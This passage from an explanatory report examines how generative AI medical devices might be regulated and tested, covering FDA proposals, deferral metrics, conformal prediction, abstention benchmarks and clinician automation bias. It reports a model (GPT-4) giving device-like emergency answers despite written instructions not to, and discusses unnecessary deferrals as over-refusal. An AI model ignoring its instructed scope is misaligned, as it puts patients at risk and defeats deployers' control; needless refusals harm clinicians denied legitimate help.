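The FDA also counts over-refusal as a failure. Otherwise, a device could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are beyond the device's competence. The device defers on 90 of those 100 and on 180 of the other 900. It has caught 90% of the cases it should not handle, but two-thirds of its deferrals are unnecessary, and doctors may begin to ignore them or turn to a chatbot that answers. A test report should therefore include both the share of out-of-competence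 cases the device defers and the share of its deferrals that are unnecessary. Which combination is acceptable depends on the harm from a wrong answer and on who is available to take the case.

The FDA would have manufacturers set their methods and pass marks before testing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that pass marks should come from the device's design requirements. She adds that the agency does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product with variable outputs, and thinks this question should come first. The objection is fair because a company that cannot state what its device should do with a patient in kidney failure cannot set a pass mark for that case.

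Models may have seen public benchmarks during training, and some benchmarks, such as the guideline questions in Med Evidence Bench, are now too easy to distinguish between systems. The FDA asks whether independent organizations could keep test sets secret and do some of the assessment. It would accept a language model as a grader if that grader met the same standard of independence as a human, from both the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested.

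#### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks don't test a device with real users on real wards, so the FDA would add a step it calls clinical confirmation. The five options, from least to most rigorous, are running the device on data from past patients, shadow deployment, sessions with actors who play patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

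In shadow deployment, the software works on live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. An insulin adviser could propose a rate for each patient on a ward for a month, and specialists could compare its proposals with the rates doctors gave and the patients' later glucose levels. The test would show how the software handles the messy information that real doctors enter, without exposing patients to its mistakes. It could not show whether a doctor would have spotted a bad rate, or what would have happened to a patient who received it.

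Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing a device's open-ended answers with those of either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes, because an insulin adviser that matched the median doctor on a night shift might fall well short of a panel of diabetes specialists. According to WSGR, the agency also raises the possibility of measuring the doctor and the software working together, or of comparing the device with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist.

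#### After a device is on sale

Manufacturers would then repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for this monitoring.

Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit, strongly favors less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product in one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for reducing earlier testing, since patients would experience the failures. A developer can test a model's dosing advice for patients with kidney failure on past cases before any patient is at risk, and there seems little reason to wait. According to Lenz,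 the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices, although its guidance allows it.

Foundation model developers could volunteer confidential information to the FDA in what the agency calls a master file, which could help reviewers judge what an update had changed. According to Innolitics, the file would include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for subgroups and commitments to give notice of updates. This is much of what device makers need to determine where a model's competence ends, but they could refer to the file only with the developer's permission and might not be able to read it. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

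### Licensing a model like a doctor

The FDA calls its approach competency-based and says that clinician credentialing inspired it "at a high level". It cites Patel and Blumenthal (2026); Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), which proposes a licensing framework; and Freyer and colleagues (2025). In a passage quoted by Eglovitch, the agency says two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The studies propose a system modeled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

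Written out as premises, the argument for such a system is roughly this:

1. Nobody can test a general-purpose system on every case it might meet.
2. Medicine has the same difficulty with doctors, and deals with it by examining a sample of their knowledge and supervising their early practice.
3. Good performance on the sample predicts good performance elsewhere.
4. Periodic reevaluation catches any later decline.
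5. Somebody answers for the mistakes that remain.

It is hard to dispute that a chatbot that accepts any question cannot be tested exhaustively, but a medical product does not have to be that broad. UpDoc avoided the problem by using fixed rules to set the dose. In its comment on the paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to claims of generalized "competency" and asks the FDA to evaluate defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate. Those tests should identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain.

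The Chamber's proposal is close to a request for a competence boundary, which is more demanding than a request for a pass-or-fail result. It also differs less from the FDA's plan than the Chamber's language suggests, since the agency would choose benchmark elements to fit each device's intended use. General-purpose chatbots would be hard to test under either approach, because someone would have to choose which of their many tasks to test.

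The weakest step is generalizing from the tasks sampled to those left untested. When a doctor can recite the guideline on kidney failure, examiners have some reason to expect that the doctor will also notice kidney failure in a laboratory report, because both abilities usually come from the same training. The AI systems in Med Evidence Bench recalled nearly every guideline but missed much of what the laboratory reports called for. A near-perfect exam score therefore cannot replace clinical confirmation. This does not prove that exams predict doctors' work better than they predict AI systems' work, because Zhao and colleagues compared the systems only with one another.

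A US medical license does not limit doctors to the work they are competent to do. Hospital rules and a dermatologist's own readiness to call a colleague usually keep the dermatologist from managing an insulin infusion. If the analogy holds, a model's exam results may matter less than whether it defers when it should. A model's blind spot can also affect more patients than one doctor's, because it can appear on the same day in every hospital that uses the model.

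Models would have to be reevaluated far more often than doctors. A doctor's knowledge fades or goes out of date over years, but a developer can replace a model overnight with a version that has not been put through the same tests. The FDA's plan to repeat benchmarks after changes addresses this, provided the device's maker learns of the change.

#### Legal authority

The FDA regulates devices, while the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and expect confusion among regulators. Lenz is less concerned about the testing before sale, because she sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. She thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may require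 new powers.

Her reading is plausible because the FDA would still be authorizing a particular device for an intended use, not issuing a license. The comparison with doctors would affect only the evidence the agency asked for. The concern is stronger for a future product that diagnosed and prescribed without supervision, because a state could regard the product as practicing medicine.

#### Who is responsible

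The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". The AMA's agentic AI framework nevertheless accepts that evidence can justify giving AI clinical authority, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. The two positions are compatible because a hospital can let well-tested software do more of the work without treating it as a professional who can lose a license or face a disciplinary board.

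The AMA also wants to divide responsibility among physicians, AI developers and healthcare organizations, and assigns separate duties to each in a brief (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Groups representing care providers put more of the burden on developers. In comments to the FDA, they asked it to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

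Providers' contracts have shifted accuracy testing to customers, as OpenAI's healthcare addendum did. The FDA's focus on the configured device suggests a way to divide the testing. A foundation model's developer can measure how often the model misjudges insulin doses for patients with kidney failure, and the company that builds an adviser on that model can test the finished product. But if a hospital then connects its own insulin protocol, it has changed the product doctors use, and neither company's results fully cover the new version.

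## Whether a model can recognize a case it should not handle

A hospital cannot test software that gives insulin advice on every kind of patient before doctors start using it, so some cases the software should not handle will only turn up on the ward. Software can try to recognize these cases by comparing them with a written scope, detecting that a fact it needs is missing, or predicting that its own answer is likely to be wrong. Comparing a case with a scope is the easiest method, but somebody has to write the scope first. Language models still often fail to detect missing facts, and their confidence is an inconsistent indicator of whether they are right.

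### Scope, missing facts and errors

If a model is intended only for adults and a doctor asks it about a newborn, both the age limit and the patient's age are in writing. The model only has to find the patient's age and compare it with the limit, and anyone can check whether it did so correctly.

Missing facts are harder to detect. A message that does not mention the kidneys looks the same whether the patient's kidneys are healthy or the doctor forgot to say they have failed. The model has to work out which facts the question depends on, then check which are missing.

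Predicting its own errors is even harder for a model. It may reduce the insulin rate by too little even if the 70-year-old is within scope and the message includes every relevant laboratory result. To notice the mistake, the model would often need the same knowledge that would have prevented it.

A general-purpose model usually has no stated scope to check a case against. For example, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT for Clinicians excludes no patients, so no patient can fall outside it. The hospital or software company that deploys the model has to write its own statement of limits. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) proposes five headings that could organize this statement: condition, phase of care, care setting, provider role and task. For the insulin adviser, these might be high blood glucose,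 acute treatment, the intensive care unit, an intensive care doctor, and proposing an infusion rate.

The deployer can also list the facts the software must have, such as the patient's age, latest glucose and potassium, and a recent measure of kidney function. The software then only has to check whether each fact is present, rather than determine which facts matter. The list does not help when the missing fact is one nobody thought to include.

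A model may recognize a limit and still exceed it. In the Weissman experiment, GPT-4 gave device-like answers to every emergency despite written instructions not to. A deployer would therefore do better to check scope in a separate program that can withhold the model's answer. The FDA's proposed benchmarks also treat staying within scope (S.2) separately from calibration and deferral (S.3).

### IDx-DR

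IDx-DR checks its input before it gives a diagnosis. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The FDA authorized it in April 2018 (DEN180001) through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

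The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, allows health care providers to use the device only to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They must take the photographs with a Topcon NW400 camera.

When the photographs are good enough, the software instructs the provider either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). When the photographs are too poor, it returns an insufficient-quality result instead of a diagnosis, with feedback to help the operator take better ones. If a patient ends up with no result, the provider must retest or refer them immediately.

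The developer, IDx, tested the IDx-DR device on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers took separate photographs of the same patients, and a specialist reading center graded these without knowing IDx-DR's results.

Both the software and the reading center produced a usable result for 819 participants. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, after correcting for the company's deliberate recruitment of some patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

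The software produced a diagnosis for 96.1% of the participants whose photographs the reading center could grade. It returned an insufficient-quality result for 38 people (the summary also gives the number as 33), and 10 of the 38 had the disease. If the software had reported all 38 as negative, 26% of those results would have been wrong, compared with 4.3% of the negative results it did give.

The quality check did not help the 25 people with retinopathy whose photographs were good enough but whom the software wrongly cleared. Recognizing a blurred photograph is a different task from recognizing an error in the software's reading of a sharp one. A later version of the device checks image quality with a separate AI component, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes as essentially the same as the original.

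The check also covers only part of the device's scope. For the rest, the FDA relies on warnings to staff not to use IDx-DR on people without a diabetes diagnosis and not to treat a negative result as ruling out glaucoma.

IDx-DR can detect when an image is too blurry to use because its developer knew in advance what a usable image looks like. A question typed into a chatbot has no equivalent of blur, since a clear, grammatical message can still omit the patient's kidney function.

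### Methods for estimating reliability

Researchers have developed several ways to decide when a model should not answer. Each produces a score for the case, and the deployer chooses a cutoff.

#### Out-of-distribution detection

This method looks for cases unlike those the model has handled before. The developer converts each familiar case into a list of numbers, usually taken from inside the model, so that similar cases lie close together. The software then measures how far a new case lies from the familiar ones and flags it if the distance exceeds a cutoff. The developer might set the cutoff at a distance that only 1% of familiar cases exceed, and those cases would be false alarms.

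The method works for a retinal device that receives a photograph of a hand. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the provider has trained the model on text about nearly everything and seldom says exactly which text. A hospital could instead measure how far a case is from those on which it has tested the model. Even then, how unusual a case is may not match how hard it is. Kidney failure is common in hospitals, so the 70-year-old's case might not look unusual.

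#### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve. These invented figures are for a model that gets 20% of all questions wrong:

| Coverage | Risk if confidence is informative | Risk if confidence is uninformative |
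|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |

With uninformative confidence, the doctors take on half the cases and the remaining answers are no safer.

A well-calibrated model can still have uninformative confidence. If it reports 80% confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone choose which questions to defer. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found a similar problem in two open-weight models that were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. Rescaling their confidence with a single parameter removed most of the calibration error, but selective prediction, in which a model defers the questions it is least confident about, helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

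#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to medical exam questions. For a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
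3. Find the score that 90% of the calibration questions do not exceed. (The exact formula adds a small correction for the size of the set.)
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than that cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the set includes any answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For the 70-year-old, the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to halving the insulin rate, 0.30 to leaving it alone, 0.10 to stopping the infusion and 0.05 to doubling the rate. The set therefore contains the first two options. The deployer could have the software defer whenever the set contains more than one option.

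The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that if they were all shuffled together, nobody could tell which case was new. If a hospital calibrates the adviser on general wards and then uses it in a dialysis unit, the assumption fails. It can also fail when the provider updates the model, because the calibration scores came from the previous version.

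Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have kidney failure, the set could contain the right answer for 92% of the other patients and only 52% of those with kidney failure, and still reach 90% overall. A hospital can calibrate separately for patients with kidney failure if it has enough of them.

The prediction sets may also be too large to be useful. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction*, the guarantee held in every setting, but the sets were informative only when the model was accurate. An inaccurate model can meet its target by keeping almost every answer in the set. The method described here also needs a fixed list of options, which a doctor asking a chatbot about insulin does not supply.

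#### Agreement across repeated answers

A deployer can ask a model the same question ten times, group the replies by meaning, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it costs roughly ten times as much as asking once.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question detects errors that vary between runs but misses errors that recur, as the comparison of Whisper transcripts did. If a model fails to account for kidney function every time, its answers will agree on the wrong dose and the comparison will not detect the error.

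#### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the model's accuracy. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two medical image models to state their confidence more accurately. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the stated confidence still could not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones. Both models were far smaller than the leading commercial models, which may do better.

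Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of one part of their study because OpenAI does not release the probabilities that conformal prediction needs. For the same reason, deployers may have little choice but to use a model's stated confidence or its repeated answers.

#### Learning to defer

The methods above estimate how likely the model is to be wrong but don't account for who would take the case instead. In learning to defer, developers train a system on past cases that record both the model's answer and the clinician's, so that it learns to hand over the cases where the clinician is likely to do better. If the model is right on 70% of a certain kind of case and the doctor on duty is right on 60%, deferring those cases would lead to more errors.

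The developer needs many cases with both the model's answer and a doctor's, and a reliable judgment of which was right. The results may not apply to other doctors, or to the same doctors on a night shift.

### When the model should answer

A confidence score is useful only with a rule for acting on it. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the cost of deferring. Answering has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and deferring costs *c*. The model should therefore answer only if (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, which rearranges to:

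*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose that interrupting a specialist costs 1 unit and a wrong insulin dose costs 20. The threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

The rule depends on *p* being accurate. Suppose the model gives *p* = 0.95 on an unfamiliar kind of case but is right only 80% of the time. At *p* = 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as the loss from deferring to the specialist. The actual expected loss from answering is 0.20 × 20 = 4, four times the loss from deferring.

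A slightly higher threshold may not solve this, because the model may report a confidence of 0.99 on other unfamiliar cases. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he and his colleagues had seen models make recommendations for patients outside the conditions in which the models were validated, with the same numeric confidence as for textbook cases. This is an observation, not a measured error rate, but it describes the situation in which the rule does the most harm.

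The expected loss from deferring also varies. If the specialist would get 3% of these cases wrong, the loss is 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6, and the threshold falls to 0.92. If no specialist is available until morning and the delay brings the total loss to 5, the threshold falls to 0.75. A provider cannot set one threshold for every hospital because it does not know who is on duty at each one.

### Exam questions without a right answer

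Much of the research on language models tests whether they decline questions they cannot answer. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MetaMedQA in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. They found significant gaps in models' ability to recognize the limits of their knowledge, adjust their confidence and identify questions that lacked necessary information.

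*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran the benchmark's 1,373 items on GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5. It argues that the original conclusion combined several abilities that may not go together, such as noticing that the right option is missing and giving lower confidence to wrong answers. A hospital should therefore not assume that a model good at one is good at the other.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 500 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and removed the right answer from half of them. They told five models to choose the best option or to abstain if none was appropriate. On the questions with no right answer, the models chose a wrong option in 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of cases.

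Adding an instruction to abstain unless highly confident cut the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

A later study found much lower rates. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, also removed the right answer from exam questions, but replaced it with an option saying that none of the other answers was correct. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a wrong option 6% to 18% of the time. When Afrasyab instead removed the patient description and offered an option saying there was not enough information, the rate was 10% to 20%.

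The models were mostly newer, but that probably does not explain the whole difference, since Claude Opus went from 81% to 18% between versions 4.7 and 4.8. Choosing "none of the other answers is correct" from a list is a familiar exam task, whereas Handler and colleagues required the model to leave its choice blank. Afrasyab also mentioned in the prompt that such an option might be right.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave models an "I abstain" option and told them that the decision had clinical consequences. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

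Machcha and colleagues tested separately how an abstain option and missing facts affect models' uncertainty. They used a language model to remove a crucial detail from each question, and added an abstain option to some versions. Adding the option generally raised the models' uncertainty far more than removing the detail did. For a doctor, a missing potassium result should matter more than the format of the question. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining.

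### Conversations with missing facts

Handler and colleagues also gave their five models 861 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, whose free-text conversations are closer to how doctors use chatbots. In 21% to 45% of cases, the models answered when they should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty or sent the person for care.

When questions lacked context, the failure rate was 73% to 96% if they seemed low-risk, but only 5% to 36% if they might be urgent. The models apparently responded more to signs of danger than to missing information. An insulin question about a stable patient contains no sign of danger, even if the doctor has forgotten to mention kidney failure.

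The low-risk figures may overstate the danger. The researchers counted any direct answer without a request for clarification as a failure, although some may have been useful and harmless. They also asked the models for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. The main grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested and had the lowest overall failure rate.

Afrasyab examined this kind of grading directly. The study deleted the second half of the last user message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checked whether the models answered as if nothing were missing. These are the failure rates with GPT-5.5 as the only grader, and with three graders from companies other than the model's own:

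| Model | GPT-5.5 as grader | Three graders from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5's failure rate roughly doubled when it no longer graded itself, partly because it was a lenient grader in general. Human graders were stricter still. In a sample of 50 answers, two independent clinicians judged that 52% and 70% handled the missing information appropriately, while the four AI graders accepted between 66% and 84%. Failure rates from AI graders are therefore probably too low.

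The deletions were crude. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 of the 33 different messages behind that sample were still answerable, and 24 broke off mid-word. A broken word is a strong clue that something is missing, but a doctor who forgets to mention a patient's kidneys leaves no such clue.

Models also do not reliably become more cautious when they have less information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which leading models remained confident as the patient histories became sparser, even when they were wrong. In *MedClarify* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B diagnosed fewer cases correctly when the researchers hid one type of information, such as laboratory results.

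#### Asking for the missing fact

A model that detects missing information can ask for it instead of deferring. *PSEBench* (2026) tested this on reports of patient safety events, including 1,362 cases with a missing fact. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about one question per case, as they should. Several weaker models often asked nothing, and the three models specialized for medicine almost never asked. The small Llama-3.1-8B usually asked four or more questions per case but still missed most of the gaps.

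This is the most encouraging result for current models, and it supports giving a model a list of required facts. But sorting incident reports is simpler than treating patients because the relevant fields are known in advance.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, used a less structured task. They took 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the available evidence, which gave 200 situations. In each one, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence revealed, Qwen asked for more in half the cases.

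Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It made 137 diagnoses, of which 105 were right. Based on the changes they report, adding the option to ask reduced this to 108 diagnoses, of which 78 were right. Coverage fell from 69% to 54%, but the error rate among the diagnoses rose from 23% to 28%, the opposite of what selective prediction should achieve. Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones.

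Qwen's questions may not have helped much. After it received the fact it had requested, 65% of its diagnoses were right, compared with 67% after it received a randomly chosen fact. It made a diagnosis more often after receiving the requested fact, but the evidence for that difference is inconclusive. These results come from one mid-sized model, and the dataset does not specify when deferring would have been right.

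#### Training a model to ask

Training can improve how models gather information. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients, rewarding it for diagnostic accuracy, communication and safety. In a separate study where psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model's interviews took a median of 60 turns, compared with eight for the original model.

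In tests built to provoke unsafe behavior, the trained model underestimated the urgency of acute risks in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5%, but it left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews. The researchers point out that a filter for harmful output would miss such an omission, because the model has written nothing harmful. To catch it, a filter would need a list of the required questions.

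### From test cases to real patients

The IDx-DR figures come from real patients in the clinics the company designed the device for, so they should apply fairly well to similar clinics with the same camera. The language model results lack that advantage because the exam questions had missing options, the conversations came from a benchmark, and the psychiatric patients were simulated or played by psychiatrists.

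The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to clinical use. Changing how researchers offered the chance to abstain changed the results a lot, and doctors on a ward do not offer a list of options at all. The tendency to answer when facts are missing probably does carry over, because it appeared in several formats and in models from several companies. Doctors may also notice a missing fact that a patient would not, but none of these experiments measured how often.

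Real cases also differ from exam questions in how often the model should decline. Half the exam questions in the Handler study had no right answer. Suppose a model declines 52% of the questions it should decline and wrongly declines 3% of the rest. On a test of 1,000 questions, half of which it should decline, about 5% of its refusals are unnecessary. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 questions are beyond its competence, it correctly declines about 10 and wrongly declines about 29, so about three-quarters of its refusals are unnecessary.

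A threshold that works in one department may not work in another. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of models' uncertainty estimates depended on the clinical specialty and the type of question. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that testing a system in one combination of condition, setting and task provides "minimal evidence" about any other. That is probably too strong. They cite research on radiology models whose ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones fell by an average of 8% at new sites, which is a good reason to test again but also means that much of the ability carried over.

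A hospital can use shadow deployment on its own wards to test whether a model recognizes cases it should not handle. Specialists would grade a random sample of the model's answers, including confident ones, and the hospital would draw a separate risk-coverage curve for patients with kidney failure. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of the model's confident answers about those patients are wrong, the specialists would have to grade about 60 such answers and find no errors. A small hospital might need months to collect that many.

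## Whether a model should warn the clinician, and how

If a model that advises on insulin can sometimes detect that its answer about a patient is unreliable, it could warn the doctor. Whether these warnings help depends on how often they are right, what doctors do after reading one, and what doctors do when none appears. Warnings also take time to read, and a doctor who sees too many may stop reading them.

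### Disclaimers in model answers

Chatbots already give one kind of warning, the general disclaimer, though much less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) sent 500 questions based on common patient searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, not suggestions to see a doctor.

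GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in the study, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The four models from 2025 averaged 0.97%. Across all years, answers about medication safety and drug interactions had the lowest disclaimer rate, at 2.5%. For medical images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

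The decline probably matters less to doctors than to patients. The prompts imitated patients' questions and went directly to the models, so the results may not match what a clinical product displays. Newer models have since replaced all those tested. A statement that the model is not a doctor also applies equally to every answer, so it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case and the type of user. Adapting it to the case would make it more like a runtime notice, but a model does not necessarily do worse on serious cases, since it might be reliable on heart attacks but not on rashes.

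### The argument for runtime notices

The case for warning doctors about particular answers rests on four premises:

1. Clinicians often cannot tell for themselves when a case is beyond the system's competence.
2. The system has usable information about which cases those are.
3. A notice changes what clinicians do for the better.
4. The gain exceeds the cost in time and in good advice that clinicians discard.

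If all four are true, the system should give notices. The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the fourth.

### Whether clinicians notice errors themselves

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The gap was probably larger on the three flawed cases, since the other three had no planted errors. About 70% of participants chose to use the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI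 Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, wrong estimates lowered the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage residents, while that of advanced residents stayed stable.

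Skeptics can point out that doctors question unreliable information all the time. Cooley calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial because physicians routinely make critical decisions under time pressure and the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute as support. Doctors also reject a lot of bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system called CORA. Physicians who had been right when CORA was wrong kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

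Cooley's criticism of the FDA's citation is fair, but the newer trials supply the medical evidence that the citation lacks. In Chanda's study, physicians still gave up a correct answer in about a third of those cases, even though they had committed to it before seeing CORA's. A doctor who asks a chatbot first has no answer of their own to defend. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check, and an insulin rate for a patient with failing kidneys is hard to check quickly.

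### Whether the system has anything useful to say

Current methods only partly support the second premise. Software can check for a listed fact, such as a potassium result, but a notice based on a model's stated confidence could be little better than random.

Signals from outside the model may work better. In the Chanda study, CORA linked its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when at least one source supported its answer and on 65.8% when none did. This is a useful signal, but it relied on physicians, and a company would have to show that software can make the same judgment.

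CORA also had an automatic signal, its own assessment before answering of whether it had retrieved enough evidence. If it had not, it searched again. Within three rounds, it judged the evidence sufficient on only 2,207 of 4,855 exam-style questions. A notice on all the others would interrupt the doctor more than half the time. Chanda and colleagues compared CORA with the underlying models only on questions where it had judged the evidence sufficient, so their comparison cannot show whether it would have got the remaining questions wrong.

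### Whether a notice changes decisions

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this premise most directly in their randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted significant errors in the recommendations for three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

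The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is good evidence that doctors can use a case-specific warning. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the gain. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If all the leading models make the same mistake about insulin in kidney failure, three of them will agree on the wrong dose and the traffic light will be green.

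Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, so a warning was much more likely to be right than it would be on a ward. The trial also used written case descriptions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on AI support for diagnosis comes from static cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations, where a doctor has to read the warning while talking to a patient.

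Other studies suggest that extra information can make clinicians' decisions worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall. A false notice can therefore waste a doctor's time and may also persuade them to change a correct dose.

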